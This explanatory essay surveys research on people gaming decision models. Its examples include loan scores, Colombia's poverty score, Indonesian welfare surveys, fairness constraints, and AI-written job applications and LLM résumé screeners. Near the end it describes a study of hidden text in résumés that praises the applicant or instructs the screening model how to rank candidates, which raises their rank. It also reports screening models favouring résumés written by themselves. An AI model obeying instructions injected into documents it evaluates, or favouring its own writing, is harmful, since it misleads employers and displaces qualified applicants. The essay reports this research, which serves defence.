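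An institution that moves second can get a worse result from a larger model. In Handina and Mazumdar's regression example, the outcome is a weighted sum of two features. People all shift their reported features by the same amount, chosen to raise the average prediction. The institution then fits its model to the shifted data. With a linear model, people shift by 1 unit and the squared error is 50% of the variance in the outcome. Adding one curved term to the model increases the shift to about 3.4 units and the error to about 78%.

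For any given shift, the larger model fits at least as well. At a shift of 3.4 units, the linear model's error would be 92%, but people facing a linear model would not shift that far. The formulas imply that the average prediction people receive falls by more than half, so both sides lose from the extra term, just as all the drivers lose from the extra road. The example depends on neither model having a constant term. Adding one would let the institution subtract the common shift and predict perfectly.

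### Better models at competing firms

A related reversal can hurt the people institutions serve. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) models several firms that each make a prediction about every user. Each user chooses at random among the firms that predict correctly for them, and each firm wants as many users as possible.

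Suppose there are three firms, and the right answer is "yes" for 60% of users and "no" for the rest. With no information about individuals, the best single model predicts "yes" for everyone and is wrong for 40%. If all three firms did this, each would get a third of the users, but a firm that switched to "no" would get 40%. One firm therefore switches, and every user can find a firm that predicts correctly for them.

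Now all three firms get better data, which divides users into two equal groups. The right answer is "yes" for 40% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the best single model is wrong about only 30% of users. The firms still disagree about the first group. In the second, a firm that predicted "no" would win only 20% of the group, less than the third it gets when all three predict "yes". All three therefore predict "yes" and are wrong about the 20% whose right answer is "no". The share of all users whom every firm gets wrong has risen from zero to 10%, even though the best single model's error rate has fallen by ten points.

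More generally, let r(x) be the error rate of the best single prediction for users with features x, and let m be the number of firms. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that firms offer both answers where r(x) is above 1/m and only the more likely one where r(x) is below 1/m. Users therefore face the error rate r(x) only where it is below 1/m. With two equally popular firms, a larger model cannot give users a worse result, because r(x) is never above one half.

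Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated markets of three to eight firms that classified 50,000 small photographs, using image features from five older neural networks. Features that gave a firm without competitors a higher error sometimes left users better off when several firms competed.

Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, found the same pattern in a simulated market built on real records of criminal defendants. When two firms used all the available features, 84% of users got a correct prediction from at least one of them, compared with 100% when the firms used only two features. Competition also helped users, and adding a few more firms was enough to raise that share to its maximum.

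Two firms that always gave opposite answers would also score 100% on this measure, however bad their predictions. The measure makes sense only if users can tell which firm is right about them and want that firm's answer. Defendants don't choose who assesses them, and loan applicants want a "yes" whether or not they would repay. In lending, the result applies most directly to good borrowers whom every lender rejects.

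There is better evidence for the mechanism, which is that more accurate models tend to agree with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

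Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rank real résumés for simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been rejected because they were unsuitable.

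Other results from the same simulations favour better or shared models. The newest models gave firms the best hires, despite their correlated errors. When all firms shared one model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked more, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) extends the theory to platforms that choose which generative model to offer. Giving the platforms more models to choose from can lower users' welfare. Adding a platform can also lower it, for instance by leading platforms to adopt weaker models to avoid direct competition. However, the paper also gives conditions under which a new platform does no harm.

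### Which institutions are exposed

Whether an institution effectively moves first depends partly on how often it updates its model. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. Spammers adapt to the filter if it stays in place for months. But if the provider retrains it every few hours, spammers who change their emails once a week benefit from planning for the filter that those emails will produce.

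Groups of ride-hailing drivers have also gamed pricing algorithms by logging off together, waiting for the algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logging back on. But Zrnic and colleagues show that in logistic regression, a common kind of model, both the institution and applicants can do better when the institution responds to applicants instead of moving first.

Competition can also make commitment difficult. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately used credit data less than its rivals would be at a disadvantage, as would a college that did the same with test scores. They suggest that a government could improve decisions by intervening. For example, a ban on using some feature would bind every lender at once.

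An institution that suspects it has too many models to choose from still has to find a smaller class that gives better results. Handina and Mazumdar's proof builds one from the applicants' loss function, which the institution may not know. They also offer a search method that tries each candidate class repeatedly and discards those that do clearly worse. The search takes more rounds when there are more classes or when the best two perform similarly, and in each round a lender would have to wait to see who defaulted. The method assumes that both sides adjust their choices in small steps on a set schedule.

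An institution also cannot count on each further restriction to improve its results. In a simulated game with 50 stages, Handina and Mazumdar found that the learner's payoff generally rose as they narrowed its options, but in some versions it rose and fell along the way.

These works use constructed games and simulated markets to show that a larger model can give a worse result. They don't estimate how often this happens to real lenders or employers, so they are a weak reason to prefer small models in general. They are a better reason to distrust comparisons of models on past records when people care which features a model uses. Even a live trial could mislead. If a lender quietly dropped a sensitive feature for a random tenth of applicants, those who had been sending random data would keep doing so because they wouldn't know that anything had changed.

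## Who loses when gaming is ignored

So far, ignoring gaming has mostly harmed the institution, which makes worse decisions than it expected. Applicants can lose too, especially qualified ones who can do little to game the model. How much they lose depends largely on whether the institution has a fixed number of places.

### Limited places

In the loan example, applicants had scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, those at 60 or above would repay, and everyone could add up to 10 points. Suppose the applicants now belong to two equal groups, A and B, with the same spread of scores. Members of A can still add up to 10 points, but members of B can add only 5, because each point costs them twice as much. The lender has money for 40% of applicants and lends to those with the highest scores, without checking how they got them.

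If nobody gamed, the bar would settle at 60 and the loans would go to exactly the people who would repay. With gaming, too many people can reach 60, so the bar rises until only 40% can pass. At a bar of b, members of A get in from an original score of b − 10 and members of B from b − 5. The bar therefore has to satisfy

½ × (110 − b)/100 + ½ × (105 − b)/100 = 0.40,

which gives b = 67.5. Members of A now get in from 57.5, and members of B only from 62.5. The lender rejects members of B between 60 and 62.5, who would have repaid, and lends to members of A between 57.5 and 60, who will default. One in 16 creditworthy members of B loses a loan this way, although the lender holds everyone to the same bar.

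| Reach of A | Reach of B | Bar | A gets in from | B gets in from | Creditworthy members of B turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | None |
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 60 | 60 | None |
| 10 | 5 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 65 | 55 | 65 | 1 in 8 |

Here the number of people displaced depends on how much applicants differ in the points they can add, not on the total amount of gaming. If everyone can add 10 points, the right people still get the loans.

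The lender may not notice the problem. With reaches of 10 and 5, only about 3% of its loans default, and it never learns that the people it displaced would have repaid.

If the lender has enough money for everyone who passes, it can leave the bar at 60. Every creditworthy applicant in both groups then gets a loan without gaming. Gaming lets in another 10% of A and 5% of B, so about 16% of the loans default. The lender bears the losses from these defaults, at least until it raises its interest rates or its bar.

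School places and job openings are usually limited, while a lender can often find money for more loans if it expects them to be profitable. Welfare is limited when the agency has a fixed budget, but not when everyone below a threshold is entitled to help.

### Why some applicants can move farther

Some ways of raising a score take money and time. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, note that each retake of a standardized test requires a fee and more hours. Opening extra credit lines also takes money, and they cite research that historical discrimination often deters African Americans from seeking them. Outright cheating can cost money too, and in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, Zhang, Khalili and colleagues give the example of students who pay someone else to sit an exam.

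People who know how a credit score works also have an advantage, because they can raise their score easily. Keswani and Celis describe two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit who each receive a $1,200 stimulus payment. One puts all of it towards the debt, while the other puts half into savings. The first ends up with a higher score, because the score depends on how much of their credit limit people use, although the two are arguably equally likely to repay a loan.

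Applicants can also get help from people who understand the rule, or from software such as AI tools that write job applications. In Colombia, local officials apparently provided the help.

These examples give good reason to expect unequal reach, but they don't measure it. The reaches of 10 and 5 points in the loan example are invented, so the harm to real applicants could be larger or smaller.

### Colombia's poverty score

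In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score to decide which families could get social benefits. Municipalities ran door-to-door interviews and processed families' answers about housing, utilities, schooling and household members. A formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families at 47 or below qualified for subsidized health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003.

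The central government gave municipal officials the formula some time after July 1997. From 1998, noticeably more people scored just below the threshold of 47 than just above it, and the difference grew in the following years. A recession in 1999 would not explain a sharp jump exactly at the threshold, though it could have made more families poor. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect benefits, and found no jump.

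Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so the cheating was mainly in the answers. Camacho and Conover searched for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical, and flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of respondents to the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31.

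This pattern suggests that someone was changing answers centrally, although families could also lie to interviewers. The motive was probably political. Camacho and Conover found that in the six months before mayoral elections, the jump at 47 was larger where the elections were more competitive. They found no such relationship at other times. They also found weaker evidence that the jump was smaller where there were more community organizations and newspaper readers. Whether a family's answers were changed may therefore have depended on whether a local politician wanted its vote.

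Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. That is about a third of the number who should have been eligible, and the cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget.

People whose scores were lowered gained access to benefits, and local politicians presumably gained votes. The losers are harder to identify. Camacho and Conover found that officials lowered scores but did not raise them, so the cheating did not directly make anyone ineligible. But the money spent on people with lowered scores could have paid for more help for people who were really below the threshold.

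Camacho and Conover leave open whether the cheating did more harm than good, because some of the people it helped may have been in real need. In the 1993 survey, families at the threshold were not much better off than the poorest, with about $49 a month per person compared with $36 for families scoring 25 or less. But this argument applies only to people whose true scores were close to 47, and the altered answers hide those scores.

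### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

An experiment in Indonesia tested whether households respond to what a welfare agency asks. Every few years, the government sends interviewers to about 25 million households to record their housing and possessions, and a secret formula uses the answers to decide who gets aid. For the 2015 round, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government to vary the questionnaire at random across all 34 provinces (*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, 2020). Interviewers asked about flat-screen televisions in half the provinces and about the number of rooms in the rest. A separate random split determined whether they asked about mobile phone SIM cards or a modern toilet.

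About six months later, a national survey asked some 290,000 households about all four items. In provinces where the aid questionnaire had mentioned televisions, reported ownership was 1.7 percentage points lower. Only 11% of households reported owning one, so this was a fall of about 15%. Retailers' sales data showed no decline, and Banerjee and colleagues calculate that at least 96% of the drop came from changes in reporting rather than ownership. A year later, the difference had disappeared.

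The other three questions had no detectable effect. Rooms and toilets are hard to hide from an interviewer who walks through the house. Hiding a television would also have helped applicants most if the formula had counted all four items. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that hiding one would have raised many owners' chances of getting aid by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items.

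No household gained by under-reporting, because the government did not use the added questions in its formula and the agencies that decide on aid cannot identify households in the survey where the under-reporting appeared. The experiment is strong evidence that some households will hide a possession they think counts against them, even when the formula is secret, but it is no evidence that hiding kept anyone else from getting aid.

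If the formula had counted televisions, only households that owned one could have gained by hiding it. With a fixed budget, those households might have taken aid from families too poor to own a television.

### How a fairness constraint can widen the gap

An institution worried about unequal treatment might add a fairness constraint, which limits how much groups may differ in a statistic such as the acceptance rate or the share of qualified applicants accepted. These constraints usually treat applicants' features as fixed. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, show that once applicants change their features in response, a rule with a fairness constraint can be less fair than one without, by the same measure. They call this "fairness reversal".

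Suppose two groups are the same size, with group A's scores spread evenly from 40 to 100 and group B's from 0 to 100. Applicants at 45 or above would repay, and everyone can add up to 10 points by gaming. A lender that ignores gaming would set the bar at 45. If the gap between the groups' acceptance rates can be at most a third, the most accurate bar that meets this limit on the original scores is 50.

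| Published bar | A and B accepted, no gaming | Gap | A and B accepted, with gaming | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 92% and 55% | 37 points | 100% and 65% | 35 points |
| 50 | 83% and 50% | 33 points | 100% and 60% | 40 points |

The gap is small when the bar is so low that nearly everyone passes, or so high that hardly anyone does. It is widest in between, here at 40. Raising the bar from 45 to 50 narrows the gap by shutting out people who score just under 50, most of whom belong to A. But these people are also closest to the new bar, so they can easily get back in by gaming. Gaming moves the effective bar from 50 to 40, where the gap is widest.

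Both groups have the same reach here, so fairness reversal can happen even when neither group is better at gaming. It does require enough gaming, since the constraint would still narrow the gap if the reach were below 7 points.

For rules with a single score, Estornell and colleagues prove that reversal happens for some range of reaches exactly when the fair rule has a higher bar than the most accurate one. They assume that as the bar rises, the error first falls and then rises, while the gap first rises and then falls. They found that real data usually fit this pattern.

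*Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (2023), a later version of the paper, adds that reversal does not occur when a rule becomes fairer by accepting more people. In the example, a bar of 33 would also satisfy the constraint, and gaming would then reduce the gap to 23 points. A lender that ignores gaming would not choose this bar, because on the original scores the lender would misjudge about 10% of applicants, compared with 7% for a bar of 50.

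The stricter bar's one advantage is that, after gaming, it produces wrong decisions for about 7% of applicants, compared with 9% for the original bar of 45. Estornell and colleagues prove that a stricter fair rule is also the more accurate one if applicants can move far enough and a cutoff can perfectly separate the qualified from the unqualified.

Estornell and colleagues also simulated gaming on three datasets, using three kinds of model and two methods for making them fair. Reversal was common when the models predicted which law students would pass the bar exam and which communities had high crime. It was infrequent when the models used many features to predict reoffending. Communities don't apply for anything, so the crime results show only that the mathematical conditions for reversal can arise in real records. Nobody has shown with these datasets that a fairness constraint backfired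 in practice.

A fairness constraint can also change how many people game. In Zhang and colleagues' model, unqualified applicants can pay to imitate qualified ones, without knowing exactly what score they will get. Cheating gains them little if the bar is so low that they would probably pass anyway, or so high that even a qualified person would probably fail. A constraint therefore encourages gaming if it moves a group's bar towards the middle, and discourages gaming if it moves the bar away from the middle.

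### Equal acceptance rates with unequal costs

Even if a fairness constraint equalizes acceptance rates, one group may face a greater burden to get in. Keswani and Celis note that earlier work on unequal burdens, by Milli and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, covered only rules without fairness constraints. Their own study examines rules that set a separate bar for each group to bring the acceptance rates closer together.

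Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly from 40 to 80 and group B's from 0 to 80. Bars of 60 for A and 40 for B would accept half of each group. Rejected members fall short by an average of 10 points in A and 20 in B, because B's scores are more spread out. If each point costs 0.1, reaching the bar would cost rejected members an average of 1 in A and 2 in B, even though the groups have equal acceptance rates.

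When acceptance rates are equal and each point costs everyone the same, the formula in Keswani and Celis comes to

difference in average cost = cost per point × share rejected × difference in average shortfall.

In the example, the difference between the groups' average costs is 0.1 × ½ × 10 = 0.5. If each point also costs members of B twice as much, the difference rises to 1.5. These averages include what it would cost every rejected person to get in, even those too far from acceptance to try. Keswani and Celis also calculate the difference for qualified applicants alone, which gives the social gap.

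They propose directly limiting the difference in costs when choosing the bars. They tested this on credit scores for about 116,000 white and 16,000 Black Americans. With a single bar for everyone, both acceptance rates and costs favoured white applicants. With separate bars and the new constraint, costs for Black applicants were lower. However, Estornell and colleagues point out that explicitly using protected characteristics such as race in decisions is often illegal, so many institutions could not set separate bars.

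### Publishing or hiding the fairness constraint

In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask whether applicants should know which fairness constraint an institution uses. They argue that publishing the constraint can cause fairness reversal, while hiding it leads institutions to reject more qualified people.

Hiding it can do harm because applicants aim for the wrong bar. Suppose the real bars are 70 for A and 50 for B, but everyone believes there is a single bar at 60. With a reach of 10 points:

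- a member of A at 62 thinks they have already passed and gets rejected, though they could have reached 70;
- a member of B at 52 pays for eight points that they don't need;
- a member of B at 45 gives up, though they could have reached 50.

Lv and colleagues claim to prove that hiding the constraint always reduces the number of qualified people accepted. Their proof is more convincing for the advantaged group than for the disadvantaged group, B. It assumes that applicants can always reach the bar they aim for, so members of B should all overshoot their real bar and pass, yet it counts some of them as rejected.

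The argument against publishing is also too broad, because publishing a fairness constraint does not by itself cause reversal. Estornell and colleagues compared rules with and without such a constraint, and applicants knew the rule in both cases. They found reversal only when the constraint made the rule stricter.

As a compromise, Lv and colleagues suggest publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one is in use. Applicants start with a guess, apply, and revise their guess after each decision. In simulations on four datasets, including credit and income records, this approach produced a smaller gap in acceptance rates than full publication and often accepted at least as many qualified people.

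But Lv and colleagues also prove that applicants eventually work out the true constraint, provided that the candidate constraints lead to different decisions. The effect is then the same as if the institution had published it, so the smaller gap may be temporary. In one set of simulations in the longer version of *Partial Fairness Awareness*, the gap rose from 0.181 after 5 rounds to 0.193 after 40, while the measure of qualified people accepted rose from 0.553 to 0.590. Few people apply for the same loan or school place 40 times, so real applicants would probably learn more slowly unless they shared what they knew.

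## Job applications written and judged by AI

A job applicant can now give a job advertisement and their work history to a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and get a polished cover letter within seconds. Many employers use similar models to read applications. Hiring is the best-documented current case of applicants using AI to game a decision, because one large job platform has given researchers records of cover letters, employers' choices and the use of the platform's AI writing tool.

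### Why a tailored letter was informative

Before these tools existed, writing a letter for a particular job took time. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) explains the value of such letters with an idea that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973. Employers can learn about a worker's hidden ability from an action that is easier for able workers than for others, even if the action doesn't improve anyone's work.

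Suppose a tailored letter brings an applicant $10 in expected earnings. A good programmer quickly sees what the job involves and writes the letter with $5 worth of effort, while a poor one would need $15 worth. Only good programmers write tailored letters, so employers can use the letters to identify them. If a tool then cuts the effort to $1 worth for everyone, all applicants send tailored letters and employers can no longer use them to tell good programmers from poor ones.

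In the loan example, applicants who all gamed the model equally stayed in the order of their original scores. Spence's letter has no original score behind it and is informative only because writing it takes some applicants more effort than others. A tool that makes writing equally easy for everyone therefore destroys that information.

### Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

Employers post small jobs on Freelancer.com, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert obtained the platform's records for coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The records cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications. Galdin and Silbert compared the records from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with those from after it.

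The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. They measured tailoring by having a language model grade proposals from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five of these counted double and concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read its details and understood its goal. A proposal that was more than 96% identical to another by the same worker scored zero on all five. The final scale ran from 0 to 18.

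Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average price was about $150. Proposals that workers spent longer on were more tailored, even when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same person. Among workers who got the job, those who had spent longer on their proposals were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. The proposals seem to have worked as Spence described, although the average worker spent only about a minute and a half on each.

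By the spring and summer of 2024, one standard deviation more tailoring was worth only $14.85. That figure understates the decline because proposals now varied more, so a standard deviation covered more points. The effect of each extra point of tailoring had fallen by almost two thirds. Proposals from the platform's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and workers who spent longer on these AI proposals got lower scores. Time spent on a proposal still predicted a five-star result, while tailoring no longer did, but employers can't see how long an applicant took.

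Other things also changed between the two periods these figures compare. For example, the average job attracted 63 applications in the later period, up from 29. The timing still points to AI, because the link between tailoring and hiring began to weaken soon after ChatGPT's release and weakened further when the platform introduced its own writing tool in April 2023.

### A simulated market without letters

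In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to the records from before ChatGPT, then simulated the market without the proposals, so that employers could choose only on price and on facts such as reputation and country. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, cite the 19% figure as though it had been observed on the platform.

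Without letters, workers compete mainly on price, and in the fitted model more able workers tend to need more money to take a job. Profile information can't replace the letters, because it explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. Average wages fall by 5%, and workers are 4% worse off even though they no longer spend time writing. Employers are very slightly better off, because they pay less for the weaker workers they hire.

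The simulation describes a market in which letters carry no information. Employers still put some value on tailoring in 2024, so the actual change by then was probably smaller than the simulated one. Galdin and Silbert had no direct measure of ability, so they inferred it from workers' prices and time spent on proposals, assuming that more able workers find this effort easier. The simulation also leaves out any effect of AI on the quality of the work.

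AI writing tools can also help employers and workers find each other. Galdin and Silbert point out that in a less crowded market, workers could use the tools to explain which kinds of job suit them. The tools do damage when workers compete so fiercely that everyone claims to be ideal for every job.

### Work histories in place of letters

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studies the launch of the platform's AI tool more closely, using 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. The data show who had access to the tool and which letters came from it, but employers could see neither. The paper measures tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between a letter and the job post.

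Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who previously wrote generic letters gained the most, so letters from good and poor writers became more alike. There was weaker evidence that access to the tool helped workers get callbacks, which on this platform are private messages from the employer.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Workers also benefited less from tailoring letters they wrote without the tool. For those letters, the link with callbacks weakened by 36%, probably because employers couldn't be sure which letters had taken effort. Employers who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't.

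Employers turned to reputation instead. The platform's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews, became a 22% stronger predictor of callbacks. A work history is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers can't build one until they win a first job, and a good letter used to be one of the few ways for capable newcomers to stand out.

Cui and colleagues suggest that the shift towards reputation may favour established workers, though they did not measure how newcomers fared. In Galdin and Silbert's records, the share of applications from newcomers, meaning workers not yet hired on the platform, rose from 13% before ChatGPT to 21% afterwards. Reputation gained weight in callbacks but not in final offers. This may limit the harm, but a newcomer who gets no callback is unlikely to get an offer.

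Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could respond by making more short trial hires and judging people by their work. This would give newcomers a way to build a record, although employers would bear the cost of trials that went badly.

Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled or in the wages they paid. The hiring result fits the simulation, where the hiring rate drops by only 1.5% and the main change is in who gets the jobs. The wage result is harder to reconcile with the simulated 5% fall in wages, but the data end five months after the tool's launch. Neither study has data from after July 2024, so both describe an early stage, when the tools were weaker than they are now.

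Effort may still improve an applicant's chances. Workers sent most AI-written letters with little or no editing. But when a worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of about 0.44%. The editing may not have caused the difference, because people probably take more care over jobs that suit them.

### Whether AI screeners pick better applicants

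Employers who receive twice as many applications have a reason to let software read them. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) cautiously cite an estimate that about 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank applicants. They tested whether general-purpose language models can choose the better of two résumés.

The researchers wrote résumés that met the requirements of 186 job descriptions, then made better and worse versions by adding or removing relevant qualifications, so it was clear which résumé in each pair was better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 96% of cases. Many other models did worse, especially when the two résumés were similar. Larger and newer models generally did better, so current ones may well exceed these figures. When two résumés were equally good, the models did not reliably rate them as equal.

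The way an employer sets up the screening also affects the results. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 roles and asked for judgments in six forms. Numerical scores generally separated better from worse qualifications more reliably than pass-or-fail decisions did. When a model compared two résumés, its choice depended partly on which one came first. The models' explanations often didn't match their decisions, so a rejected applicant who acted on the explanation could work on the wrong thing.

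The evidence on bias between groups is mixed. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias when they varied names associated with race, ethnicity and caste. Castleman and colleagues found that models chose equally qualified people from different groups at different rates. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black and women candidates.

### Screeners that favour certain models' writing

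A screener may also respond to which model wrote an application. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models write new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools became common. They then used the same models as judges.

Most models strongly favoured their own version over the human one, even after Xu and colleagues controlled for content quality. On their measure, this bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. When models compared their own version with another model's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, while GPT-4o and a Llama model had no consistent preference.

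Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. Two simple remedies reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. One was to tell the screener to ignore where a résumé came from, and the other was to combine its vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognizing their own writing.

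AI users have this advantage over applicants who don't use AI, so it will harm fewer people as the tools spread. To study what happens when everyone uses AI, Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and had nine of those models score the applications from 1 to 10.

The screeners broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letter, they scored letters from Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above the same candidate's average, and letters from a small Llama model 0.53 points below it. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. For comparison, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than weaker ones on their CVs alone. Screeners especially rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement.

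Pagan and colleagues then gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters from one model, and the 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the most harmful pairing, the difference between the models pushed about two of the stronger candidates out of the top 25. Chance variation pushed out about two more, as it did even when everyone used the same model. The choice of tool can therefore lose a good applicant an interview, but real applicants would rarely divide so neatly, with every strong candidate using the worst tool.

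Pagan and colleagues argue that people without paid tools are at a disadvantage. Their evidence is that letters written by two small models that can run on a laptop did badly with the screeners. But many people without a subscription would use a free online chatbot, which may be much better than those models.

Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, found that the AI models then available differed greatly in how much they improved a résumé's score. They scored résumés for a product manager's job before and after various models edited them. With GPT-4o's edits, résumés from people in other occupations scored about as well as unedited résumés from people in the right one. Edits by GPT-3.5, previously OpenAI's free model, made little difference. But OpenAI had since replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, and in a later test applicants using that model did almost as well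 as those using GPT-4o. So the disadvantage of relying on free tools can change greatly with a new release.

On Freelancer.com, the AI tool went mostly to workers who were already established. It came with membership plans that cost $8.95 a month or more, and Cui and colleagues found that workers on these plans had better reputations and applied for far more jobs. About a third of those who had the tool never tried it.

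### Text inserted to sway the screener

Some applicants add text to their résumés that is meant for the screening model, sometimes in white letters that a human wouldn't notice. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested such text on two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, using pools of ten résumés for an IT support job. The text added no qualifications. One version praised the candidate, and the other told the model how to rank them.

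When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one résumé contained the text, that résumé rose by about four places under DeepSeek-V3.2. This is close to the maximum average gain of 4.5 places, since the average starting position in a pool of ten is 5.5. Under GPT-4o-mini, the résumé rose by only 0.6 places when the text was praise, but by 2.4 when it was an instruction.

The gains shrank as more applicants inserted text. With DeepSeek-V3.2, they were close to zero once about eight in ten did so. But applicants who refuse to insert text can still lose places. If eight of ten applicants gain an average of a quarter of a place, the other two fall by an average of one.

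Inserted text can also put weaker candidates ahead of stronger ones. Baxi and colleagues created pools of five candidates with ten years of experience and five with only five years. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the candidates, a less experienced candidate who inserted an instruction rose by 6.5 places on average. The average starting position of the five weaker candidates was eighth at worst, so the instruction must usually have taken them to first or second place. The gain under GPT-4o-mini was 2.6 places.

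Employers have some defences, though Baxi and colleagues did not test any. In Roy and colleagues' audit, requests hidden in résumés succeeded up to about 96% of the time without safeguards. The rate fell below 6% when the system clearly separated the résumé's text from the employer's instructions and stated who was allowed to change the rules. The safeguards worked better with some models than with others.

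### Two tickets for every applicant

Cohen and colleagues propose a way to help applicants with weaker tools. The employer runs every résumé it receives through its own language model, scores both versions, and keeps the higher score. Each applicant gets two chances, or "tickets", to score high enough. The employer doesn't need to know which tool each applicant used.

Suppose some qualified applicants have résumés that will fall short of the bar unless a language model improves the style. A good tool gets such a résumé past the bar 60% of the time and a weak tool 20% of the time. The employer's model succeeds 50% of the time. If p is the chance of success with the applicant's tool and h is the chance with the employer's model, then

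chance of acceptance = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − h).

Applicants with the good tool now get in 80% of the time, and those with the weak tool 60%. Both groups do better, and the gap between them halves from 40 percentage points to 20. In general, the second ticket multiplies the gap by 1 − h, so the better the employer's model, the smaller the gap.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the scheme never widens the gap or makes qualified applicants in either group worse off. The employer's model has to completely replace a résumé's style, so that h doesn't depend on which tool the applicant used, and the employer has to be able to keep its bar where it was. Cohen and colleagues assume that the employer wants to accept as many qualified people as it can without accepting anyone unqualified. It can then keep the same bar if the best tool among applicants is at least as good as its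 own. If the employer's model is stronger than that, it might lift unqualified people over the old bar, which the employer would then have to raise.

They also prove that the gap shrinks towards zero if the employer repeats the step many times. The proof assumes that the employer's model is at least as good as the best tool among applicants. Keeping the bar requires the reverse, so both conditions hold only if the model and that tool are equally good. In practice, no bar keeps out every unqualified applicant, and each repetition would give unqualified applicants another chance to pass.

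Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 résumés from designers and project managers. They counted applicants as qualified if their occupation matched the job. A random half of the applicants could use GPT-4o, the same model the employer used, and the other half had a weaker tool or none.

| Job | Tool of the disadvantaged half | Qualified applicants accepted, one ticket | Qualified applicants accepted, two tickets | Gap, one ticket | Gap, two tickets |
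|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | None | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Project manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 13% | 4 points | 3 points |
| Designer | None | 22% | 38% | 27 points | 1 point |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 points | 8 points |
| Designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 36% | None | 1 point, in favour of the disadvantaged half |

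The second ticket helped most when the disadvantaged half had no tool, and it made little difference when they had GPT-4o-mini. Even with two tickets, the employer turned away most qualified applicants because it required a high score to keep unqualified ones out. The scoring program only compared the résumés' words with those in the job description, so the results may differ when a language model scores the résumés.

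Whether employers should want this depends on why some applications are better written than others. If the difference comes only from the tools applicants use, a second ticket removes an unfair advantage. But if good writing still partly reflects effort, as it did on Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, the second ticket also hides useful information about that effort from the employer.

The proposal also assumes that the employer can take everyone who clears the bar. If interview slots are limited, applicants who clear it only because of a second ticket could displace other qualified applicants.

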